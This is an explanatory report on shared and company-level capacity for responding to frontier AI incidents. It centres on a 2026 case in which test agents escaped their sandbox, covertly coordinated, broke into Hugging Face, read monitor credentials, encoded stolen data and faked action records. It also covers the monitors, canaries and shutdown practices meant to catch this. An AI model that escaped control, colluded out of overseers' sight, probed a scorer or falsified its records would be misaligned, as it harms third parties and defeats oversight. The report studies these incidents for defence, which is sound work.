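# Shared and company-level capacity for responding to frontier AI incidents

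## What it takes to respond to a frontier AI incident

Incident response is the work of detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from an incident once it has begun. Companies have long had teams for this, mostly to deal with intruders in their computer networks. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, complicate the job because a model can cause the damage as well as be an attacker's target. A frontier AI incident is an event in which a highly capable AI model, or its theft or misuse, causes or nearly causes serious harm. Between July and October 2026, four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security company's chief operating officer.

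Responding to a frontier AI incident requires people, tools, access, authority and money, all of which must be in place beforehand. Each developer can keep its own, several developers can own them jointly, or a public body can hold them. The best arrangement depends a good deal on what a response uses up and who has these resources now.

### Three kinds of incident

An agent is an AI model connected to software tools, so that it can run code, open websites or send messages in pursuit of a goal. Sometimes an agent acts outside the bounds its operator set. In October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and a standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave this an official name, "control incident". Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026)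 defines a control incident as an agent taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.) A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

The word "uninstructed" narrows the official definition considerably. If an agent follows commands that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection), the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event falls outside their definition. That makes sense for studying why agents misbehave, but it helps responders less, because nobody knows in the first hour whether an attacker was involved, and the term "frontier AI incident" covers incidents with and without an attacker.

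Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. If they are stolen, anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't shut it off. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an incident as ordinary cybersecurity when the AI system is the target, as it is in weight theft. Large-scale misuse requires no break-in or malfunction. For example, people might use a working model to attack hundreds of companies or to get help with a weapon.

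There is no agreed threshold for when an embarrassing AI incident becomes an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A company's own team can manage without a settled threshold because its managers decide when to call people in, but a team that serves several companies needs a written rule for when it responds and for whom.

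### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that discussions of AI incidents often treat as one. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Information sharing is the continuous exchange of findings about threats and weaknesses among developers, researchers and governments, so that all of them can prepare. It depends on trust, which fades if participants expect to be fined or sued for what they share. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a particular event has met defined criteria. It usually goes one way, from company to government, and a law or an order usually requires it. Incident response is the real-time work of containment and repair after someone has identified an incident.

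In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Members may use this information to improve their incident response plans in advance. As the Forum describes it, the agreement does not commit members to lend each other engineers or machines.

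The brief also warns that a duty to report does not create the ability to respond. Suppose a law obliges a developer to notify an agency within a day, and the developer does so. If the official who receives the message has no access to the model, no investigators on call and no power to disconnect anything, the incident will continue even though the agency knows about it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants response capacity to grow in parallel with reporting obligations. Its members have an interest in narrow reporting duties, which the brief argues for elsewhere, but this point holds however broad the duties should be.

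### One incident, from alert to restart

In a hypothetical incident, a developer leaves several hundred copies of an agent training on long programming tasks over a holiday weekend. They run in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment whose only exit is a gateway that permits connections to a short list of addresses. Someone has mistyped an entry on that list, so one copy can reach addresses that should be blocked. It finds a password that an employee of a medical-supplies distributor left in public code, logs in to the distributor's rented cloud account, and starts running its programming jobs there, which severely slows the distributor's ordering system.

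On Saturday night, someone at the developer sees a monitor's alert about traffic to an unlisted address, and a technician at the distributor sees jobs that nobody scheduled. The technician cannot tell whether the cause is a runaway agent or a human thief with the same password. The two companies' needs at this point are quite modest: staff on duty who can read both network and agent records, a published contact who answers at night, and monitors that cover the model and its tools as well as the network. Monitoring the model and its tools is the newest requirement. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that conventional monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised agent actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Gruetzemacher treats verification as a separate step between detection and response, and in this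 case it takes an hour of comparing timestamps by phone.

Containment means stopping the incident from spreading before anyone has removed its cause. The developer halts the offending copy and pauses the rest, since all the copies share a model and a faulty gateway. That decision needs a person with the authority to pause a very expensive training run on a holiday. Company policies can be vague about such decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down xAI's framework because xAI lists sensible steps, such as revoking accounts and shutting a system down, but says only that it "may" take them.

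The jobs in the distributor's account keep running after the agent is halted. An agent can reach many connected services, so isolating one machine may leave others open. For this reason, the workshop participants wanted responders to cut off credentials and permissions instead. In this case, only the distributor or its cloud provider can do that. If the developer's engineers logged in without permission to kill the jobs, they would commit a second unauthorised entry. On a holiday weekend, it may take longer to find someone with the legal authority to act than someone with the technical skill.

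For larger incidents, the authority has to come from the state. Gruetzemacher divides containment measures into three classes of increasing severity: closer monitoring and targeted isolation; cutting networks and denying computing power; and shutting down power supplies. For accidents, he says, operators can install automatic circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. When an AI system works against its responders, he calls for deliberate escalation, which he thinks requires authorisation at the level of national security. He calls the framework preliminary, and its upper classes concern catastrophes far more serious than a stalled ordering system. There is also a more everyday reason for automatic measures. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports.

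By Sunday the investigation needs evidence, much of which ordinary computer operations would overwrite. The developer should keep the model's weights, checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), the sandbox itself, network logs, and even the actions that its controls rejected, according to the summary of the federal practices in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six records that investigators need:

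- the prompt and its context
- the tools the agent had
- a log of its actions and decisions
- the permissions that people or other agents had given it
- its outputs and where they went
- a snapshot of its configuration

No one party has all the records needed to respond to an incident. TechRadar points out that when a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the record of what the agent did, while the company whose systems the agent touched holds the audit logs for those systems. The vendor can see that its agent sent a command, but only the company can see what the command changed.

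Investigators then try to reproduce the event, which is harder with AI than with ordinary software because the same model can behave differently under similar conditions. One replay proves little, so they may have to run the scenario hundreds of times on computing power that the developer had meant for something else. The federal practices also call for people to verify key facts and for models outside the originating model's family to cross-check them, so a developer with only one family of models has to go to a competitor. If the investigators cannot establish how far the problem reaches, the company may have to switch off far more than it needs to. Japan's AI Safety Institute names excessive system-wide suspension as a risk of relying on standard response methods for AI.

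Recovery starts with removing the cause. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment too early merely resets the situation, and in the invented case the agent has left a scheduled task in the distributor's account that would restart the jobs on Monday. After removing it, the developer rebuilds from verified copies of the model, software and settings, corrects the gateway, and replays the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. Because the incident happened during training, careless correction could also reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to do the same thing less visibly. The federal practices call for recovery procedures that avoid both.

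The distributor must also carry out its own recovery. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists what organisations like it require: quarantine, preserved evidence, manual fallback, coordination with vendors, legal reporting and continuity of service. The distributor has to take orders by telephone for three days, with extra staff. It also faces bills for forensic consultants, lawyers and rebuilt systems, which arrive well before anyone has settled who was at fault.

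If thieves had copied the model's weights instead, repairing the developer's own network would have contained almost nothing, because the copy would be on someone else's computers. Cloud providers, police and perhaps foreign governments would have to contain it. In a misuse case, the developer can close the accounts involved, but the people under attack have to do the rest of the work.

### What a reserve could hold

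A shared reserve is a stockpile held in common. The hypothetical case suggests what a reserve for AI might contain, but some of the items are permissions and records, which can't be stockpiled. A reserve can only arrange access to those in advance.

| Item | Use in a response | Who controls it today |
|---|---|---|
| Responders on call | Every step, starting with the alert | Developers and hired contractors; the state has some experts |
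| Model access, weights and checkpoints | Reproducing and correcting the behaviour | Developer; government testers have access by agreement |
| Agent logs | Reconstructing what the agent did | Developer, or whichever vendor hosts the agent |
| Audit logs of affected systems | Establishing what the agent changed | Victim and its cloud provider |
| Forensic tools and playbooks | Faster investigation, fewer improvised decisions | Scattered among companies; many do not exist yet |
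| Models from a different family | Cross-checking findings | Other developers |
| Spare computing power | Replaying incidents, rebuilding systems | Cloud providers and large developers |
| Clean backups | Restarting from a known-safe state | Developer for its models, victim for its own systems |
| Power to disconnect | Containment | Each owner for its own systems; cloud provider under contract; state under law |
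| Classified threat intelligence | Identifying an attacker, warning others | State |
| Cash | Contractors, idle machines, victims' losses | Each developer and victim, from its own budget or insurance |

Tools may be the weakest part of response capacity. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes current response practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised. Its list of things still to be developed includes software that can detect tampering with a model, automated rollback to known-safe checkpoints, and standard playbooks for providers, deployers and regulators. Companies cannot pool tools that do not exist yet, but a common fund could pay for their development.

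The US government has only some of what it needs to respond to an incident. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow work in classified settings alongside experts from other agencies (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). That is unusually deep access for an outsider, but it is meant for testing. A right to examine a model on an agreed schedule falls well short of a right to enter a developer's systems at short notice. CAISI also lacks the large companies' manpower, technical staff and computing power, according to Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

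### Who could keep it

Company-level capacity means the responders, tools and reserves that one developer keeps for its own incidents, usually with lawyers and forensic firms on contract. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's view that the affected developer leads the response. Under mutual aid, developers keep separate teams but agree to lend each other staff and equipment, usually for reimbursement. In the invented case, a rival might send two investigators and run the cross-checks on its own model.

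Pooled capacity goes further by placing responders, tools and reserves in one body that serves several developers or the public. Developers could own that body jointly and fund it through dues or through a retrospective assessment, which all members would pay only after an incident. Its core would be a standing team of responders who are employed and on call before an incident happens. The Frontier Model Forum plans to develop and distribute safety tools, which would supply one part of such a body.

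A public body would draw on taxes or compulsory fees and could hold legal powers that no company has. The US government has taken steps toward such a body but has not yet created one. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) reproduces a passage of the US AI Action Plan headed "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response", but the text under that heading calls for adding AI to existing response doctrine, which is a smaller step than hiring a team. An executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA, according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*. The clearinghouse coordinates efforts to find and fix software flaws, so it works mostly before an incident.

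Combining company, shared and public response capacity is probably more realistic than relying on only one of them. A developer could handle the first hours itself, call on a jointly owned team for investigators and spare machines, and turn to a public agency when someone has to order a disconnection. Any shared team also has to plan for a common-cause incident, in which a single problem, such as a flaw in shared software, affects several developers at once.

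Four ideas from economics bear on who will pay for these arrangements. The first is the public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and which one person can use without leaving less for others. If a response team stops a dangerous agent from spreading, everyone the agent could have reached is safer, including companies that contributed nothing to the team.

A club good is a shared benefit that members can withhold from those who do not pay. The right to call a standing team at night could be a club good, although members might find it hard to refuse a non-member whose incident also threatened them.

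Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. A developer that expects its rivals to fund a capable incident response team has a reason to contribute little. If every developer reasons this way, the team will be too small.

Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. A developer that counts on a shared team and fund might check its gateway settings less carefully before a holiday weekend. Insurers face the same problem and commonly make the customer pay the first part of any claim.

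## Who responded to the incidents of 2026, and how fast

The AI incident of 2026 with the fullest public record is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing entered part of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials, source code and some private data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and were looking for clues about how its automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, did the rest. Nobody connected the attack to OpenAI until nine days after it began.

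### Warnings at OpenAI before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to respond earlier. Around 26 May, one of its internal teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were leaving each other messages on an internal server meant to supply them with software packages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

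The agents kept using the package server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. From this point OpenAI worked quickly. It took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again on 8 July.

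Responders found the message board eight days before the rebuild, but OpenAI concedes that the leaders in charge of detection and response still did not know about it when the rebuild happened, or understand why agents talking to each other mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in governance and monitoring.

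Extra responders probably would not have changed the outcome on 27 June. OpenAI had a working alert, and its on-call staff traced the activity correctly but wrongly judged it too minor to stop a test. A shared team would therefore have helped only if a rule had required OpenAI to refer the case to it. OpenAI is now writing similar rules for its own staff, with triggers that will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

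The restart on 7 July is a better case for outside help. OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over a server when it resumed the same kind of test about a day after the rebuild. A reviewer from another company, with no evaluation schedule to keep, might have asked what the agents had been saying to each other. That could have delayed the restart long enough to matter, although nobody can know whether the reviewer would have spotted the second way out.

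### From the attack to its source

OpenAI's chronology dates the first leak of Hugging Face's internal configuration to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Hugging Face therefore contained the attack within two and a half days of the first leak. The company's own timeline begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems.

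Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to pick out serious security signals. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several layers of monitoring produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were not given enough urgency, and nobody connected them while the agents were still active. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

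The day of the week mattered at both companies. OpenAI's June alert came on a Saturday, its package server failed on Saturday 4 July, a public holiday, and its next important alert came on a Sunday. Round-the-clock cover is expensive for one company, so a shared duty desk is an obvious option, but OpenAI already had staff on call and Hugging Face fixed its paging without a partner. Hugging Face was also a victim here, and a team set up by frontier developers for their own incidents might not have been watching its network.

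After cutting off the agents, Hugging Face closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, which The Decoder identifies as the FBI. It told the public on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack but did not know whose it was.

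The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, while OpenAI's report gives 17 July. At the time, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents had caused the breach.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created.

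Later that day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. This exchange revealed the source of the attack. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

A shared team acting as a trusted intermediary could plausibly have saved the most time here. Hugging Face could have given the team the server names and accounts it had found, and the team could have asked every large developer to search its records for them. Doing this on 16 July would have saved up to four days. The actual saving may have been less, because it is not known when Hugging Face first found OpenAI's server name.

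Faster tracing would have done little for Hugging Face, since the attack on it had ended. It would have helped OpenAI more, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents before they broke further into its own systems on 19 July. Matching server names would also have needed very few people. It is closer to information sharing than to incident response, and the Frontier Model Forum's members already had an information-sharing agreement, but Hugging Face had not signed it.

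OpenAI's chronology gives no reason for the delay of five and a half hours on 19 July, so it could reflect a lack of staff, slow diagnosis or uncertainty over who could stop a test. Outsiders would have needed access to OpenAI's systems on a Sunday before they could do anything. An internal rule looks more promising than outside help. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that a flag from its new monitors is false. Under a similar rule, the tests would have stopped at around 13:00, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

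Those new monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that if they had been running in July, they would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

Shutting down the research model took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, and it halted training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it found and closed one more saved version. Only the developer could have known where all the copies were, so a shared team would also have had to wait for OpenAI to locate them. OpenAI is building tools that would let its responders halt evaluations across the whole company.

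### What the victim's responders had to work with

Hugging Face's investigators had good records of the agents' actions, but these held more than 17,000 events, most of them failed attempts. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that noise from thousands of failed paths hid the one that worked. Reconstructing that path by hand was impractical, so the investigators used AI.

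Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. They refused because the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used its own hardware to run GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company says this let it do in hours work that would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company, which would have been a good reason to do so even if the commercial models had accepted the requests.

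The agents had encoded much of what they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding.

This was a shortage of tools that a shared reserve could have filled. The reserve could keep a capable model tested and ready on its own machines, or arrange for commercial providers to lift their filters for responders they had already vetted. Hugging Face advises choosing such a model before an incident. The number of hours lost to the refusals is unknown. The company also had an unusual advantage for a victim, because running large models is part of its business. A medical distributor or a town council would probably have had neither the hardware nor anyone who knew how to use it.

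### The outside investigators

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to work on the intrusion. CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's lawyers, an ordinary arrangement after a breach. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 29 July that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, had been checking its understanding of the agents' actions since the early days of the response.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated why the agents behaved as they did. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

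The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and a dump of 1.2 million message board entries. This was too much for them to read, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these copies made errors and say they could not rule out deliberate deception by the copies. They could not question the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down, even for its own researchers. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained faked records of what an agent had done, although the fakes they found were small tests and easy to spot.

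The investigators depended heavily on their host, OpenAI, which had planned for two days. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It received a set broad enough to cover nearly all the relevant activity only on the third visit. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the company's own investigation.

METR and Redwood played no part in containment. They reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company had traced the attack. A standing team with access agreed in advance could have started sooner, and with more than three people it could have checked more of the AI's reading by hand. It could also have brought a model from another developer, as the federal practices recommend. Pooling might well relieve these shortages of people and tools, but it may not improve access to data,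 because OpenAI was still assembling the records while the investigators were there.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published its 37-page account on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood published their 91-page account. The attack on Hugging Face had ended 44 days earlier. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had not checked its claims.

Each organisation seems to have paid for its own part of the response. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face brought in its own forensic specialists. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues estimate was worth about $400,000. That comes to roughly $67,000 a day for three people's computing, which gives some idea of how much a shared reserve would need to hold. We don't know the total cost or whether OpenAI reimbursed Hugging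 Face.

### The other incidents

Far less is known about the response to the year's other incidents. The table counts days from the start of each event. It lists the takeover of OpenAI's package server separately because OpenAI detected that takeover long before it knew about the Hugging Face incident.

| Incident | Start | Days to detection | Days to notice of the victim | Days to public disclosure |
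|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | 26 June | 1 to the first alert, 9 to recognising the takeover | OpenAI was the victim | 40 at most |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | About 2 by Hugging Face, 9 by OpenAI | 9 (Hugging Face already knew of the attack, but not its source) | 5 by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Breaches disclosed by Anthropic | April for the earliest | Unknown | Unknown | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
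| Access to a Medicare portal in Australia | 18 June | Unknown | 84 | Unknown |
| Gemini test incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta test incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Even the Hugging Face row is incomplete. The agents also used accounts on four other outside services, and it is unknown when their owners found out.

Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Some dated from April, at least three months earlier. The right remedy depends on when Anthropic found them. If it found them only in July, it was slow to detect them. A shared team could not have responded to breaches that nobody had noticed, but it could have asked every developer to search its old test records as soon as the first case was known. If Anthropic knew earlier, it was slow to disclose them, and a warning in May or June might have led OpenAI's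 on-call staff to take the alert of 27 June more seriously.

The Medicare case raises the same doubt. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and its portal was accessed on 18 June. The Australian government received a report on 10 September, 12 weeks later. If the developer knew about the access, a lack of engineers can hardly explain the delay, because sending a notice takes a decision and a telephone call. In that case, a reporting deadline would have helped more than a larger response team. If the developer did not know, it needed better monitoring of where its agents went.

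In both cases, the wait may have hurt the victim more than the developer. An organisation that does not know about a break-in cannot replace its passwords or check its records, even if many responders are on call elsewhere. Hugging Face avoided this problem because it caught the intruder itself.

At least three AI developers had incidents connected with Irregular, a company that carries out security tests for AI developers. The incidents during tests of Google's Gemini and of a Meta model are both linked to it. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI described other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the one at Hugging Face.

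Developers already share some of the people who test their models, but they have no shared team to respond when a test goes wrong. A shared contractor could warn all its clients after the first accident, if its contracts allow it. It could also spread a single mistake, such as a badly configured test environment, to several developers at once. It is unknown whether the Gemini and Meta incidents had the same cause. Two separate company teams could each investigate their own case thoroughly and still miss a common fault, whereas a team working for both would have both sets of records to compare.

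## The case for capacity inside each developer

In July 2026, staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face did most of the urgent work themselves. This matches the Frontier Model Forum's description of incident response as "primarily led by the affected developer's technical, legal, and security teams". Outside lawyers, forensic consultants and security contractors may support those teams, and government agencies may also help in serious cases. The Forum does not compare this arrangement with a shared team, so the case for keeping capacity inside each developer also needs other sources.

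At the start of an incident, a developer's own engineers know far more about its systems than an outside team would. They built the training environment, so they know which server supplies software and what traffic is normal for a working agent. They also know which customers would suffer if a model went offline. They have the agent logs, the saved versions of the model and the credentials needed to halt it. An outside team would have to get access to all of this and learn what it meant while the incident continued.

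Speed may be even harder for an outsider to match. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures can move faster than people can respond. If so, the first response has to be an automatic stop built into the systems where the agents run. Outsiders could help design it, but the developer's engineers would have to install it and keep it working as those systems change.

Another argument, from responsibility, is that a developer that pays for its own failures has a reason to prevent them, whereas a shared fund would create moral hazard. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had significant engineering costs, delayed research and moved staff to security and safety work. It concludes that companies should treat security for autonomous systems as part of the cost of deployment. However, the argument holds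 only for costs that reach the developer. The developer does not pay for a victim's forensic work or lost sales unless a court or contract requires it to, or it chooses to out of goodwill.

### Deployment corrections

An early and detailed version of this model came from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, asked what a developer should do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. They wanted developers to be able to restrict a model quickly without always having to withdraw it, and they listed five kinds of restriction:

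- blocking particular users or groups of users
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing or filtering some of its capabilities
- prohibiting some uses, such as high-stakes applications
- shutting the model down, which can go as far as destroying it

The process for using these tools has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Most of the preparation consists of decisions that people make badly under pressure, such as what should trigger a restriction, who can order it, and what customers will use while the model is unavailable.

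One of the paper's scenarios shows why a developer's knowledge of its customers matters. A company raises the hourly limit on user requests to its model, which makes it practical to build agents on top of it. Journalists then discover that some of these agents are helping to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team sees the news, and its manager calls an emergency meeting with the chief information security officer. They follow an existing playbook and restore the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. An outside team could have reached the same decision, but it would have needed the list of exempt customers. The scenario also shows that outsiders can help, since journalists found the problem before the company did.

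O'Brien and colleagues recommend that each frontier developer have a dedicated incident response team, modelled on the security operations centre, which typically monitors an organisation's systems day and night. They also want customer contracts to give developers the right to restrict a model, so that nobody can treat an emergency restriction as a breach.

They acknowledge that the main weakness of leaving these decisions to the developer is its incentive not to act. Restricting a model can lose the developer money, damage its reputation and cause legal trouble, and a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may lose ground to rivals that do not. A large, well-equipped response team does not remove that pressure. They propose an industry-wide approach in which developers, regulators and standards bodies share threat information and manage the incentives together, so even this early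 case for internal teams relies on some cooperation between companies.

Most of the tools in the 2023 framework also restrict only customers, a gap that became important in 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests, so blocking users or limiting their requests would not have stopped them.

Developers have since started to work on that problem. OpenAI told lawmakers that it was developing automated shutdown capabilities, according to a Reuters report cited by SC Media. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman describes how the company uses its own models to check code changes and help fix weaknesses before deployment. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a security sprint in which researchers from Cathedral, an outside firm, would join its staff in using OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. The arrangement lets OpenAI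 bring in outside skill without giving up control, because it chooses the partner and the timing.

A sprint like this mostly finds ways into a system, while a response drill tests things like whether the person on duty at night knows how to halt a training run and believes they are allowed to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which the company has since rewritten, promised response drills covering stolen weights, severe misuse and pauses in training. The government's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* series, run by CISA, put companies through simulated multistage AI incidents to examine their procedures and find gaps in both industry and government plans. Tabletop exercises are discussions, so they can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but they can't show whether a shutdown command works.

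### The ten federal practices

The most detailed official guidance on a developer's own response capacity is a set of ten voluntary practices, grouped into five phases, that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. ExecutiveGov reports that members of a NIST consortium group on agent monitoring and containment gave feedback.

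The first practice, **prepare**, covers technical controls. Agents should have only the access they need, run on machines that the developer discards after use, and reach the network through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted addresses. Developers should restrict unauthorised communication between agents and look especially hard for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". People and AI systems therefore need to test the controls before anyone relies on them. A written control policy should set out the response to defined scenarios, and software should enforce it automatically.

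The second practice concerns people and includes severity scores, drills, a channel for outsiders to report problems, and independent auditors who check the developer's controls and monitoring. Senior leaders should allow training or testing to start or restart only if they find the risk acceptable. National Law Review notes that one risk assessment can cover several runs, which greatly reduces paperwork for a company that starts new runs every day.

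To detect incidents, developers should define each agent's permitted scope, then monitor the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. They should also plant canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its scope. Developers should distrust their own monitors too. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs, and developers should treat anything an agent writes as a possible attack on the system reading it. At least two groups should work on monitoring, because the people who build a monitor are poorly placed to find its blind spots.

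When responding to an incident, developers should preserve evidence and check whether similar agents took part or the same control failed elsewhere. They should shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, shutdown policies should also cover monitors that fail or show signs of tampering. Under such a rule, a broken monitor could stop a healthy training run, but without it an agent could escape supervision by disabling the monitor. Responders should then revoke the credentials the agent used and remove any hidden routes back in.

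Before restarting after an incident, the developer should test that its monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work. It should also record who decided to restart and what risk remained. With that record, an auditor could review a decision like OpenAI's to resume cyber tests on 7 July.

The last three practices cover reporting to affected parties, government and the public. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it only passed through to reach others, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. After meeting its legal duties, a developer can voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA.

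The agencies name tasks and leave staffing to each company, so the staff in this table are an inference from the work involved.

| Phase | Staff it presupposes | Tools it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Security and infrastructure engineers, testers who attack the controls, an executive who can refuse a run | Isolated machines, gateway, automatic shutdown, drill scenarios |
| Detect | Analysts on duty who can read both agent and network records, a separate group to test the monitors | Monitors at four levels, canaries, logs that agents cannot alter |
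| Respond | Incident manager, forensic investigators, someone with authority to pause training | Evidence storage, models from another family, controls for revoking credentials |
| Recover | Engineers to rebuild systems, researchers who understand the training run | Verified copies, a replay environment, spare computing power |
| Report | Lawyers, a contact for victims, a liaison with government | Contact lists, transcripts that are safe to share |

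A large developer already employs most of these people, though perhaps on other work. The Frontier Model Forum suggests building on the staff and procedures that companies use for incidents outside AI. The table also shows that the agencies do not expect a developer to be self-sufficient. They put the developer in charge and have independent auditors from outside the company check its work.

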